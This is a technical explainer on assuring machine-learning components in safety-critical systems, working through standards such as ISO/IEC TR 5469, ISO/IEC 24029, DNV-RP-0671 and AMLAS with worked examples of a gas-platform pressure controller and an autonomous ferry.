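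Oil IT Journal's *DNV GL's Data Quality Assessment Framework* reports that the 2017 edition of DNV-RP-0497 built on ISO 8000-8, which rates data as correct or incorrect, and describes the approach as formalistic. Such a rating cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. A team that uses DNV-RP-0497 for machine learning should therefore include balance and representativeness among its criteria, and ISO/IEC 5259-2 is the obvious source of measures for both.

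Some defects arise before the data reach an archive. For example, a pressure sensor that sticks at 60 bar produces plausible values, and a neural network trained on them may learn that the pressure stays at 60 bar regardless of the valve's position. DNV's *Assurance of data collection and transmission in sensor systems* (2023) describes a technical assessment of the sensor infrastructure, including how it handles failures, and a separate assessment of the organisation that runs it.

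### Testing what the network learned

Clause 9 of TR 5469 covers verification and validation of class II data-driven models at every usage level except D. It describes two general approaches to the difficulties set out in the first section, such as the missing specification.

The harder approach is to extract knowledge from the network that people can understand. If this succeeded completely, the team could treat the network as class I. Engineers can already draw heat maps of the internal nodes that contributed to a decision, which help when the network does something unexpected. But explaining some layers is not enough to justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate the explanation. Sometimes it is better to write the extracted knowledge into a conventional program.

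The other approach is to judge safety indirectly, from how the developers built and tested the model. TR 5469 ties this to the hazard analysis through four criteria for the data:

- The data include every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis.
- For each risk, the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it.
- For each such situation, there are enough test data, and they are diverse enough.
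- The results stay stable when the inputs vary in ways that a person would regard as the same case.

Combinatorial testing is among the techniques that TR 5469 recommends borrowing from conventional software. Suppose a blocked gas outlet is one cause of high pressure on the platform. It could happen at different flow rates, temperatures, liquid levels and numbers of producing wells. With three values for each of these four factors, there are 81 combinations. Combinatorial testing can cover every pair of values from different factors with nine well-chosen tests, though these can still miss a fault that needs three particular values at once.

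The last criterion is partly about overfitting, in which a model adapts to irrelevant details of its training data and does badly on new data. Developers can detect this by keeping the test data separate, and a different team or organisation can run the tests. TR 5469 also suggests using smaller models where they perform well enough. A process FMEA, which analyses what could go wrong at each step of the training, can find sources of bias such as a labelling rule that two people apply differently.

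Testing a controller can be difficult because there may be no correct answers to compare its outputs with. Nobody can say exactly how far the inlet valve should close at 74.3 bar, for example. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking a relation between outputs. For example, if the pressure rises by one bar and everything else stays the same, the controller should never open the inlet valve further. Developers can also compare two versions of the system, but versions trained on the same data are likely to have the same gaps.

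Accuracy is a poor summary of such tests. If 100 of 10,000 test cases involve high pressure, and the network gets half of these wrong and everything else right, its accuracy is still 99.5%. TR 5469 warns that a single metric can hide safety problems in this way, and suggests using several, including the rate of safety-related errors.

Dangerous tests can't be run on a live separator, so most of the high-pressure tests will have to run in a simulator. The team therefore also needs evidence about the simulator. According to TR 5469, it should suit the purpose, be able to reveal faults, contain correct data and algorithms, and reproduce real-world measurements. A simulator that matches the platform at 60 bar may still be wrong at 79 bar, where there are few measurements to check it against. Physical tests also show effects that a simulation can easily miss, such as hardware delays.

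### Proving a property of the network

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they maintain their performance when conditions vary. Part 1, which India issued as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview. According to TR 5469, it classes the methods as statistical, formal or empirical. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), is a full international standard on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets a requirement. It explains that statistics can demonstrate robustness, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis.

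The analyst describes the network exactly in mathematical terms, states the requirement mathematically and applies a method that yields a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The toy example below shows how each result can arise.

Suppose that a very small network receives only the pressure x, in bar, and closes the inlet valve by this percentage:

10 · max(0, x − 70) − 5 · max(0, x − 76)

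The valve must close by at least 40% at every pressure from 75 to 80 bar. Testing thousands of pressures would still leave gaps between them. The analyst can instead calculate with the whole range at once, which is a simple form of abstract interpretation. Over this range, the first term is between 50 and 100, and the amount subtracted from it is between 0 and 20. The result is therefore at least 50 − 20 = 30.

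This is below the required 40, but no real pressure gives 30, because the two extremes occur at opposite ends of the range, so the result is inconclusive. If the analyst splits the range at 76 bar, the lower part gives at least 50 and the upper part at least 60 − 20 = 40, which together prove the requirement. If the requirement were 60%, an input of 75 bar would be a counterexample, because the valve closes by only 50% there.

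Splitting can take a lot of computation. Halving the range of every input gives two pieces for one input, about a million for 20 inputs and about 5 × 10³⁰ for the 102 inputs of the leak-rate networks in the hydrogen forecast. Good tools split only where necessary, but ISO/IEC still acknowledges that formal methods can scale poorly. This is less of a problem for a separator, which has few measurements, than for a camera image with millions of pixels.

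ISO/IEC 24029-2 applies such methods to four properties, including stability, sensitivity and relevance. Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. For example, sensor noise should not move the valve. Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change, although a note to the definition seems to reverse this by describing a more sensitive network as less likely to react to informative changes. Relevance ranks the inputs by their effect on the output, and the pressure, for example, should rank well above the outdoor temperature.

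Reachability is the most useful of the four for the platform, because it concerns whether the AI can bring its environment into a given set of states, such as any pressure above 80 bar. The analyst needs a model of the plant to answer this, and the proof is only as reliable as that model. Proving that a network is stable does not prove that it is correct, since a network that always leaves the valve open is stable.

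### How much of IEC 61508 carries over

Annex A of TR 5469 interprets each of the software techniques in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 for AI and marks most of them as applicable. This gives only limited reassurance, because the annex covers only class I elements, which existing standards can already handle.

IEC 61508-3 lists tests that run every statement and every branch of a program. Annex A allows these tests for libraries and for the code that describes a model, but notes that they are less informative there than for traditional code. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so one test at 60 bar can run the entire program without showing how the network behaves at 80 bar.

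According to Annex A, formal proof is possible to some extent, but hardly for a whole AI application. Coding standards suit the general-purpose libraries but are very difficult to apply to the models. The annex also rejects stateless design, in which a program keeps no memory of earlier inputs, as inappropriate for AI elements. That seems too sweeping, since many simple networks calculate each output from the current input alone.

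Annex A marks traceability between requirements, design and tests as applicable to AI, but according to clause 9, a trained model has no individual specification statements to trace. These can both be true because clause 9 is about class II. But a supplier who cites Annex A for the trained network in the pressure controller is probably misapplying it.

### What DNV adds

DNV-RP-0665 is DNV's counterpart for the machine learning component. DNV describes it as a set of assurance activities and requirements that keep applications aligned with their purpose and within acceptable risk. According to DNV's *AI training course*, the user determines the complexity level of a high-risk application and identifies the requirements that apply. The requirements cover organisational maturity, the management of data, risks and decisions, project planning and control, and the processes of the machine learning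 life cycle.

They also cover seven features of the application: performance, robustness, transparency, security, privacy and data protection, fairness, and human oversight. Fairness and privacy hardly matter for a separator, and the team can record why. Human oversight matters a lot if the safety calculation relies on the operator at all. The list is a useful check on the hazard-based tests in TR 5469, which could cover pressure thoroughly but miss an attacker who alters the training data.

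In the course material, DNV defines AI assurance as establishing what requirements the AI must meet and verifying that it meets them. This is narrower than the "justified confidence" in the definition Hafver uses. If nobody wrote a requirement for a blocked gas outlet, the network can pass every verification and still fail when the outlet is blocked. DNV also uses "model validation" to mean comparing a model's output with independent real-world observations, which is a third meaning of validation to record in the project glossary.

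According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, DNV-RP-0665 refers to the practices on data quality, sensor systems and digital twins, and DNV-RP-0671 refers to DNV-RP-0665. These references are consistent with DNV's modular claims.

| Evidence | TR 5469 | ISO/IEC 5259 | ISO/IEC 24029 | DNV-RP-0497 | DNV-RP-0665 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the data | Four criteria tied to the hazard analysis | Characteristics, measures and reporting | Not its subject | Framework for measuring against the team's criteria | Data management |
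| Capability of the organisation | Process guidance | Management requirements in Part 3 | Not its subject | Framework for measuring capability | Organisational maturity |
| Soundness of the training | Overfitting checks and process FMEA | Not its subject | Checks during design and development | Not its subject | Life cycle processes |
| Performance of the model | Tests by hazard, simulated and physical | Not its subject | Statistical and empirical methods in Part 1 | Not its subject | Performance |
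| Robustness of the model | List of methods | Not its subject | Formal methods in Part 2 | Not its subject | Robustness |
| Quality of the code and libraries | Annex A, based on IEC 61508-3 | Not its subject | Not its subject | Not its subject | Quality management |

The criteria in TR 5469 are the best starting point for the pressure controller because they are based on the hazards. The team can then use ISO/IEC 5259-2 to measure data quality, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 is worth the effort if the neural network is small. A company that already follows DNV's practices can organise the same evidence under DNV-RP-0665.

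### How many tests are enough

Suppose that the network fails in a fraction p of all pressure disturbances. The chance that it gets through n independent disturbances without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is no more than 5%, a record without failures supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the true fraction is below p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed failure probability | Tests needed without a failure | Time needed at one disturbance a week |
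|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 299 | About 6 years |
| Below 0.001 | 2,995 | About 57 years |
| Below 0.0001 | 29,956 | About 570 years |

The 300 events in the acceptance criteria therefore support a claim of just under 1% for each cause. If one test fails, the team needs more tests to support the same claim. For a claim of 0.001, it would need about 4,740 tests with no other failure. If the team corrects the model instead, it has to start counting again because the corrected model is a new one.

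For a function that operates continuously, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), where λ is the failure rate. This chance falls to 5% when T ≈ 3/λ, so the team needs about that many hours without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ. For a rate of one failure in 10 million hours, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, that is about 30 million hours. One controller running continuously would take about 3,400 years, and a hundred identical controllers running in parallel would take about 34 years.

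These figures assume that the tests are independent and represent operating conditions, and that the model does not change. Platforms tend to violate all three assumptions.

A sensor that takes one reading per second produces about 31.5 million readings a year, but each closely resembles the one before, so they can't be counted as separate tests. If a disturbance occurs once a week, a year of data tests the controller's response to it 52 times. Even with no failures, 52 tests show with 95% confidence only that the probability of failure per disturbance is below about 5.6%.

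Unrepresentative tests are harder to notice. Suppose the network fails in 5% of disturbances caused by slugs of liquid arriving from the wells, and never otherwise. Slugs cause 1% of disturbances when the team runs its tests, so the overall failure probability is 0.0005. The claim that it is less than 0.001 is therefore true, and the network has a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. As the wells age, slugs come to cause 20% of disturbances. This change in operating conditions, a form of data drift, raises the failure probability to 0.01, ten times the claimed limit, even though the network is unchanged.

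TR 5469 recommends including rare events with serious consequences in the data more often than they occur in practice. If the team ran 299 of its tests with slugs, a network that fails in 5% of such cases would almost certainly fail at least once. If the network passed them all, the team could claim a failure probability below 1% for slugs. Slugs would then add at most 0.0001 to the total failure probability if they cause 1% of disturbances, and at most 0.002 if they cause 20%. The team can therefore calculate in advance how much drift is possible before its claim no longer holds. This method works only for conditions that somebody has identified.

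Retraining violates the last assumption. Markussen and colleagues recommend evaluating a model periodically and, where necessary, retraining it as part of regular maintenance. If the team retrains the model every three months, each version faces about 13 disturbances. Handling all 13 without a failure supports only the claim that the model fails in less than about 21% of disturbances. In a 2026 announcement, DNV likewise calls for regular updates to the evidence as models and data change.

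Developers can also undermine the calculation before the controller starts up, by testing many versions and keeping one that passes. Suppose a team trains 20 networks, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 disturbances. Each has a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team therefore needs a fresh set of tests for the version it chooses.

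### Testing the parts separately

The same numbers apply to car makers. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind the approval of a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It uses the term "Approval Trap" for building a system first and then trying to establish its failure rate through road tests alone, which would take a large fleet many years.

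Werling and colleagues propose designing the system with redundant parts and testing each part. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Werling and colleagues estimate their failure probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, because even a sensor that has missed no pedestrians could still fail. The probability that two sensors fail together is then about (1×2 + 1×3 + 2×3) / 1002², or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To reach the same estimate by testing only the finished car, they would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

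The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for this first calculation. If fog blinds two sensors together in one encounter out of 10,000, the probability of failure is ten times higher than the estimate, and a sample of 1,000 encounters will probably include no such case. The estimates are also averages, and 1,000 encounters without a miss show only, at 95% confidence, that the sensor's probability of a miss is below about 0.003.

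The platform's barriers similarly reduce the evidence needed. If an independent shutdown system backs up the network, the claim about the controller can be modest enough to test.

### Same data, different models

A more basic objection is that evidence about data does not determine what the network will do. Peter Ladkin, a retired professor from Bielefeld in Germany, raised it on a mailing list for system safety specialists when the draft of TR 5469 went out for comment (*ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, 2022). He had argued a year earlier that the draft's writers "had got the wrong end of the stick".

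Ladkin pointed to two results. Ross Anderson's group at Cambridge had shown that training on the same data in a different order can produce a network that behaves differently, because training adjusts the parameters step by step and each step starts from where the last one ended. Researchers at Google had shown that most deep networks, perhaps all, are highly underspecified, meaning that many different models can fit the training data and do equally well in the usual tests, yet behave differently in new conditions.

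The objection matters because TR 5469 describes the training data as taking the place of a specification, and a specification that permits many behaviours, some of them dangerous, is a poor basis for approval.

The natural reply is that the team installs and tests only one of the networks that the data could have produced, with its parameters fixed. Once they are fixed, the order of the training data has no further effect on the controller. Similarly, two programmers working from the same written specification produce different programs, and the approver examines the one that the supplier delivers.

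This reply is correct as long as the team tests exactly what it installs. According to the text of DNV-RP-0671 reproduced in Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, an AI component results from implementing models, data and algorithms. Developers often compress a network or convert it to another format before installation, so the tests have to cover the resulting version.

But the reply does not fully answer the objection. An approver can check two different programs against the same written specification, but has to check a network mostly by testing it, and two networks can both pass 2,995 tests and respond differently to the next disturbance. This is most serious for the indirect approach in clause 9, because careful development with good data can still lead to more than one behaviour. The published text of TR 5469 similarly warns that even a well-designed data set does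 not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour for each risk. Evidence about the data therefore cannot replace tests of the model. After retraining, the team has to repeat those tests in full, even if the data have hardly changed.

Ladkin also passed on a broader remark, that senior people in AI thought it quite possible that deep learning "does not work", and that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) might be more promising. Deep learning now plainly works and is in everyday use worldwide, and much of reinforcement learning relies on deep networks anyway. The objection about training data does not depend on this remark, because even a network that performs extremely well on average can respond differently from another network, trained on the same data, to the one disturbance that ruptures the separator.

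The team can use this by training several networks on the same data, in different orders and from different starting values, and comparing their responses to simulated disturbances. The hydrogen forecast similarly uses disagreement between its seven networks as a sign of uncertainty during a leak. Before installation, the team can use disagreement to identify which disturbances the data do not cover well enough, and so decide what to record or simulate next. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the networks share any gaps in the data.

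## Building the argument for the whole system

The platform team now has recordings of pressure disturbances, test results for the network and a calculation for the shutdown system. An approver cannot judge the whole system from these alone. The tests are weak evidence of safety if the sensor that feeds the network can stick at 60 bar, and the calculation depends on how often the controller forces the shutdown system to act. The team therefore needs an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about the system to evidence and states its assumptions.

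Offshore companies have written such arguments for decades. After explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the public inquiry called for a safety case that the operator would update regularly and after major changes, as DNV researchers McGeorge and Glomsrud recall in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024). They also report that assurance cases for complex systems easily become cluttered and hard to maintain, partly because people write work plans, system models and test methods into them as claims. They advise teams to refer to an established method and argue only that the method suits the case. The platform team, for example, has to justify the assumption that a valve's hidden failures arise at a constant rate, but need not explain how to calculate the valve's probability of failure on demand.

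### What DNV-RP-0671 requires

DNV's method for building such a case around AI is DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023). Hafver explains that it sets requirements on the assurance process, which then produces the requirements on the AI components, their use and the evidence. Two teams can therefore follow the practice, which contains no fixed list of techniques, and end up with different requirements.

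A company needs an account and a subscription on DNV's Veracity platform to read the full text. DNV's public descriptions and its researchers' open papers explain the process but don't give the wording of each requirement. Operations Engineer reproduces the six principles behind the process.

| Principle | Purpose | Example on the gas platform |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder focus | Find the people affected and what matters to them | Include gas customers as well as the crew |
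| Evidence-based argumentation | Structure and present what the team knows | Link each set of disturbance tests to the claim it supports |
| Systems approach | Uncover behaviour that arises only when parts interact | Check how often the controller triggers the shutdown |
| Risk-based approach | Direct the work to uncertainty that could hurt someone's interests | Study slugs of liquid before outdoor temperature |
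| Modularity | Manage complexity and help companies work together | Let the sensor maker argue for the sensor |
| Life cycle perspective | Protect stakeholders for as long as the system exists | Revise the argument after retraining |

Under the systems approach, the team examines the AI component's agency: how people use it, how much authority it has over them and over other components, and how much it does without supervision. DNV warns that less agency does not always mean less risk, because the AI may do a task better or faster than the alternative. The separator's pressure can rise by 0.5 bar per second, so a controller that waits 20 seconds for an operator's confirmation can lose 10 bar of margin.

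The practice does not cover the management systems or work processes of the organisations involved. A team that needs evidence about those has to use another source, such as ISO/IEC 42001. On its web page *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, DNV calls the practice "invaluable in proving compliance with any laws or regulations". That claim is overstated, because the practice offers no legal advice on compliance.

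### From stakeholders to evidence

The process starts with the people the system affects, including bystanders. In *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification*, Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024) show one way to identify them by applying a related DNV method to a self-steering passenger ferry. They map the objects, people and conditions around the ferry, use this map to list the stakeholders, and work out what each one needs or fears before searching for losses and hazards. The map can include people such as kayakers, who have no part in the contract between the ferry company and the shipyard.

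The team then writes these needs, along with the requirements of laws and standards, as claims. *How to trust systems with AI inside* (Pedersen, 2023) describes two checks on each claim. The team first validates the claim against the stakeholders' interests, which can show that it is unjust or irrelevant, and then collects evidence to verify that it is true. The claim "the ferry detects 99% of vessels" may be true and still be useless to the kayaker if "vessel" means a boat longer than six metres. Pedersen's use of "validate" adds a fourth meaning of the word to the project glossary.

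Glomsrud and colleagues sort the evidence into three types. Observations come from trials, simulations and operation. Insights come from studying how the component works inside. Circumstantial evidence concerns the developer's knowledge and ability to do the job. Many of the records that suppliers keep under IEC 61508, such as those on staff competence, are circumstantial by this classification. Insights are scarce for a neural network, so the argument has to rely more on observations.

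DNV-RP-0671 also gives guidance on building a probabilistic model to calculate how uncertainty about the parts of a system affects a claim about the whole. The team has to judge separately how strong the knowledge behind each number is, because the calculation treats a failure probability of 1% the same whether it comes from 299 successful tests or from an engineer's guess.

Claims can conflict, and Hafver gives the example of accuracy and privacy. A ferry's cameras, for instance, may detect people in the water better at a resolution high enough to reveal passengers' faces. Hafver presents assurance as a basis for agreeing on a trade-off that respects both interests. The ferry company could delete the images after each crossing. This approach works less well when the stakeholders can't agree, because somebody then has to decide. Some trade-offs should also be ruled out. A team that also follows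 IEC 61508 cannot accept a shorter distance to kayaks to get a faster timetable, because the standard does not allow income to offset harm.

### Assurance modules and contracts

Under DNV-RP-0671, each company that carries out the process produces an assurance module, and assurance contracts keep the modules consistent. Assurance contracts are technical statements, although a purchase contract can refer to them.

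McGeorge and Glomsrud take the exact form of such a contract from computer science:

K = ({A₁, …, Aₙ}, G)

Here, A₁ to Aₙ are assumptions about everything outside the component, and G is the guarantee. A component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever all the assumptions hold. If one assumption is false, the user cannot rely on G, even if the component works as its supplier described.

To connect two modules, somebody has to show that one company's guarantee implies the other's assumption. If the controller's developer assumes a pressure reading within 1 bar of the true value, the sensor maker has to guarantee that accuracy or better. McGeorge and Glomsrud give each connection its own small module. If the owner later buys a different sensor, the team needs a module for the new sensor and a new check of the connection, but can keep the rest of the argument. In the academic method they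 adapted, replacing a part could require going through the argument for the whole system again.

This logic cannot reveal an assumption that nobody wrote down. Glomsrud and colleagues search for missing assumptions by studying the ferry's commands. Its motion planner sends target positions and speeds to the system that controls the thrusters. The planner could fail to send a command or send the wrong speed, position or heading. They trace each error to wrong instructions from the control level above the planner, a fault in the planner, incorrect information about the surroundings, or thrusters that do not respond as expected.

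The search produced four assumptions for the planner: someone has entered a valid route and a safe minimum distance, the obstacle data are accurate, the data on the ferry itself are accurate, and the thrusters bring the ferry to the position ordered. Glomsrud and colleagues matched each assumption with a guarantee from another component or, for the route, from whoever is responsible for the ferry.

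Their contracts specify data "within a minimum (agreed) accuracy" but give no figures, so nobody can yet check whether a particular sensor is good enough. They also leave to later research the question of how a contract can determine the simulation tests. The ferry example therefore shows how to write contracts, but provides no evidence yet that they prevent collisions.

### Three companies and one ferry

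A hypothetical ferry can show what happens when the figures are available. It crosses a harbour at 4 metres per second, about 8 knots, and must stop before it hits a stationary kayak in its path. Three companies make different kinds of claim, following the division in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022). The supplier's claim is about the component's properties, the integrator's is about the system's intended use, and the operator's is about its actual use.

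| Company | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship operator | Top claim: on this crossing, the ferry stops at least 10 m from the kayak in at least 98% of encounters | The other two modules and the operator's sailing rules | Both sub-claims hold on this crossing |
| System integrator | Sub-claim: the ferry stops within 50 m of a detection in at least 99% of encounters | 299 stopping trials without a failure | The ferry's speed is at most 4 m/s |
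| Model supplier | Sub-claim: the detector reports the kayak at 60 m or more in at least 99% of encounters | 299 staged encounters in clear weather without a failure | Visibility at the camera is at least 200 m |

The integrator allows three seconds before the ferry starts to slow, during which it travels 12 metres at 4 metres per second. If it then slows by 0.25 metres per second every second, it needs another 4² / (2 × 0.25) = 32 metres to stop. That makes 44 metres, and the integrator adds six more for currents and a full load, which brings the figure to 50 metres.

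Detecting an obstacle at 60 metres and stopping within 50 leaves the required 10 metres. Each sub-claim allows failure in at most 1% of encounters, so detection or stopping fails in at most 2%, whether or not the failures are independent. The evidence supports each sub-claim with 95% confidence, which gives at least 90% confidence that both are true. A real ferry would need a much stronger claim, or an independent barrier behind the detector.

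The supplier assumes good visibility, and the operator has to guarantee it. Suppose the operator keeps the ferry at the quay whenever the harbour forecast gives visibility below 200 metres. This rule doesn't guarantee the supplier's assumption, because visibility in front of the camera can be worse than forecast.

One morning the forecast is good, but fog drifts across the route. The detector reports the kayak at 30 metres. The ferry covers 12 metres before it starts to slow, which leaves 18 metres for braking, so it hits the kayak at √(4² − 2 × 0.25 × 18), or about 2.6 metres per second. The supplier's and integrator's tests are still valid, and only the connection between the operator's guarantee and the supplier's assumption was wrong.

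If 3% of encounters happen in unforecast fog, and the detector reports the kayak at 30 metres in half of those, fog alone causes failures in 1.5% of encounters. With the failures that the sub-claims already allow, the total could reach about 3.5%, so the operator can support a top claim of only 96.5%.

The operator could fit a visibility meter next to the camera and slow the ferry in fog. At 2.5 metres per second, the ferry travels 7.5 metres before it starts to slow and another 12.5 before it stops, so it would stop exactly 10 metres from a kayak detected at 30 metres. But the supplier has never tested the detector's range in fog, and would have to add a guarantee of 30 metres, supported by tests.

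Suppliers have a reason to list many assumptions, because each one makes their guarantee easier to support and leaves work for somebody else. The operator is last in the chain, so it should ask for the list before buying the detector.

### What the 2026 position paper adds

On 25 March 2026, DNV announced a position paper with four foundations for trustworthy AI in safety-critical industry:

- A system model covers the AI together with the people, equipment and surroundings it interacts with.
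- A modular risk model divides complex risks into manageable parts and takes account of uncertainty.
- Structured arguments link claims to evidence, assumptions and reasons.
- Continuous assurance keeps the evidence and the risk assessment up to date as the system changes.

All four foundations were already among the 2023 principles. Stakeholder focus, first on that list, is not a separate foundation. DNV's tone has also changed. In 2023 it announced that AI "requires a new approach to risk", but in 2026 Christian Agrell, who directs its AI assurance programme, said that industry does not need "to start from zero".

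The main addition, a practical one, comes from DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, the web page for the position paper, which states that existing assurance methods for AI have to be combined with MLOps, the routines that software teams use to release, monitor and update learned models. On the ferry, these routines could log the visibility at the camera and alert the operator the first time it fell below 200 metres during a crossing. That would expose the false assumption, perhaps before a kayak was in the way. DNV also arranges its framework in four levels: the AI component, the AI-enabled system, the operational context and governance.

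DNV describes the paper as aligned with DNV-RP-0671, not as a replacement for it, so a purchase contract should still cite DNV-RP-0671. Readers should be more cautious with DNV's marketing. *Shaping the future of AI assurance*, DNV's account of the launch event in San Francisco, includes the claim that 95% of industrial AI pilots fail because nobody can trust them to scale safely, but pilots also fail because they cost too much or do not work.

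### AMLAS and the learned component

The ferry's model supplier still has to write the argument inside its own module. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for this, developed at the University of York. AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the team completes an argument pattern, a partly written argument with blanks for project details. AMLAS therefore specifies much more of the argument than DNV's public descriptions of its practice do.

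In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) apply the stages to a car that must recognise stop signs. They start from the hazard of driving past a sign and ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful driver. The camera takes many images of each sign, so they can convert this rate into a requirement for single images. The detector must find the sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of images, and the detector must place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

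At 30 images a second, even a 1% limit would allow a false stop sign about every three seconds. The car therefore needs another component that lets it brake only after the detector has found the sign in several images. In DNV's terms, the detector's safety then depends on a guarantee from that component.

Paterson and colleagues then translate the three requirements into a single one that developers can use in training, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are false and how well it locates the signs. The detector must reach this score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and sign damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. A detector that does well on one requirement can still reach a high combined score while doing poorly on another. Paterson and colleagues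 accept that a single threshold is rarely enough for safety, and they require the team to show that the three original requirements are still met.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its first argument pattern contains the assumption that the safety engineers for the whole system have correctly identified the requirements for that component. Hawkins and colleagues expect the safety case for the whole system to justify this assumption. An AMLAS case therefore fits well as the supplier's module in an argument under DNV-RP-0671, provided that the integrator or operator guarantees the assumption.

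The assumption can fail in practice. Paterson and colleagues report on a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, it emerged that the system could classify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the designers had not identified. This led to a review of the original hazard analysis. More tests against the old requirements would probably not have revealed the problem, since no requirement covered it.

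Other teams have used AMLAS for automatic braking, sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts. These cases suggest the method is usable, but Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how effective it is. AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples before they go into service, so it suits the ferry's detector better than a pressure controller that learned by trial and reward. According to *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025), AMLAS also does too little to show that a component stays reliable when its operating environment changes. The paper proposes an extension, AMLAS-r, to address this.

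DNV and York are now working together on the safety of autonomous systems, and DNV reports that the two groups visited each other in early 2026.

### Free arguments and fixed method tables

IEC 61508 is more prescriptive about software. Its tables list techniques for each stage of development and grade them by SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission.

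| | DNV-RP-0671 | AMLAS | Method tables in IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Whole AI-enabled system | Learned component | Safety-related software |
| Fixed in advance | Assurance process | Stages and outline of the argument | Techniques recommended for each SIL |
| Left to the team | Claims, methods and evidence | Requirements, methods and pass marks | Choice among techniques, with reasons for omissions |
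| Main weakness | Two cases can be hard to compare | Depends on correct requirements for the system | Few techniques suit learned behaviour |

Integrators can abuse the freedom that DNV-RP-0671 gives them. An integrator whose detector often misses kayaks could make a claim only about boats longer than six metres, support it with excellent tests and never mention kayaks. A more honest competitor would include kayaks and report a worse figure. An approver who compared the two cases might prefer the wrong ferry, and two approvers who each saw one case would have no common measure for judging them. With a method table, both integrators would have to account for the same techniques.

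But such a comparison covers the work and not its result. Two suppliers can complete the same table for SIL 3 and deliver software of very different quality. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, point to a large gap between the integrity a developer claims for software and the evidence that the developer followed a process. They propose narrowing this gap with an explicit argument about the product itself.

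Defenders of argument-based assurance also reply that nobody can list methods for a technology that does not exist yet. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in use, although deep learning has since gone from a research subject to an everyday tool. The standard's tables recommend running every branch of a program, which reveals little about a neural network.

This reply shows that fixed lists are not enough, but it does not stop anyone from choosing favourable claims. One remedy is to fix the top claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, requires every AI system to achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope "without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life. That prevents the crudest evasions, but the integrator could still choose a favourable scope, such as a harbour without kayaks.

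British nuclear regulation combines safety cases with compliance with standards. According to *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, nuclear plant operators write safety cases against high-level goals, and the regulator avoids prescribing how to meet them. But where a system's reliability depends significantly on software, the regulator's principles also call for compliance with appropriate standards.

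The platform team can similarly use the method tables for the conventional code and the shutdown system, and an argument for the network, where the tables give little help. An approver can also constrain that argument without prescribing methods, by asking for a claim about every hazard in the hazard analysis and the name of whoever guarantees each assumption. The ferry's integrator could then leave kayaks out of the argument only by removing them from the hazard analysis, where an approver who knows the harbour would expect to find them.

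## Getting approval and keeping it valid after changes

An assurance case has no effect until someone with the authority to do so accepts it. For the pressure controller, this may be the platform owner's safety engineer. For a ship, it is the flag state, the country that registers it. Other organisations offer certificates, but buyers easily misread them because each one covers something different.

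| Approval | Who grants it | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The company manages its AI work in an organised way | Whether a particular model is safe |
| IEC 61508 certificate | An independent assessor | A component suits safety functions up to a stated SIL | Whether the plant uses it under the stated conditions |
| Technology qualification | The company that will use the technology, often with DNV as verifier | A new technology works within stated limits | Conditions outside those limits |
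| Class notation | A classification society | A ship meets the society's rules | Whether the flag state accepts the ship |
| Safety certificate for an autonomous ship | The flag state, or a society acting for it | A ship is safe enough for the operation described | Later changes to the ship or its use |

The EU AI Act does not require additional outside approval for the pressure controller. If the controller is high-risk under the Act because of its role in gas supply, the provider carries out the required conformity assessment itself.

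### A certified company with an unsafe model

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to set a policy for AI, assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Auditors from a certification body check this by interviewing staff and sampling records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

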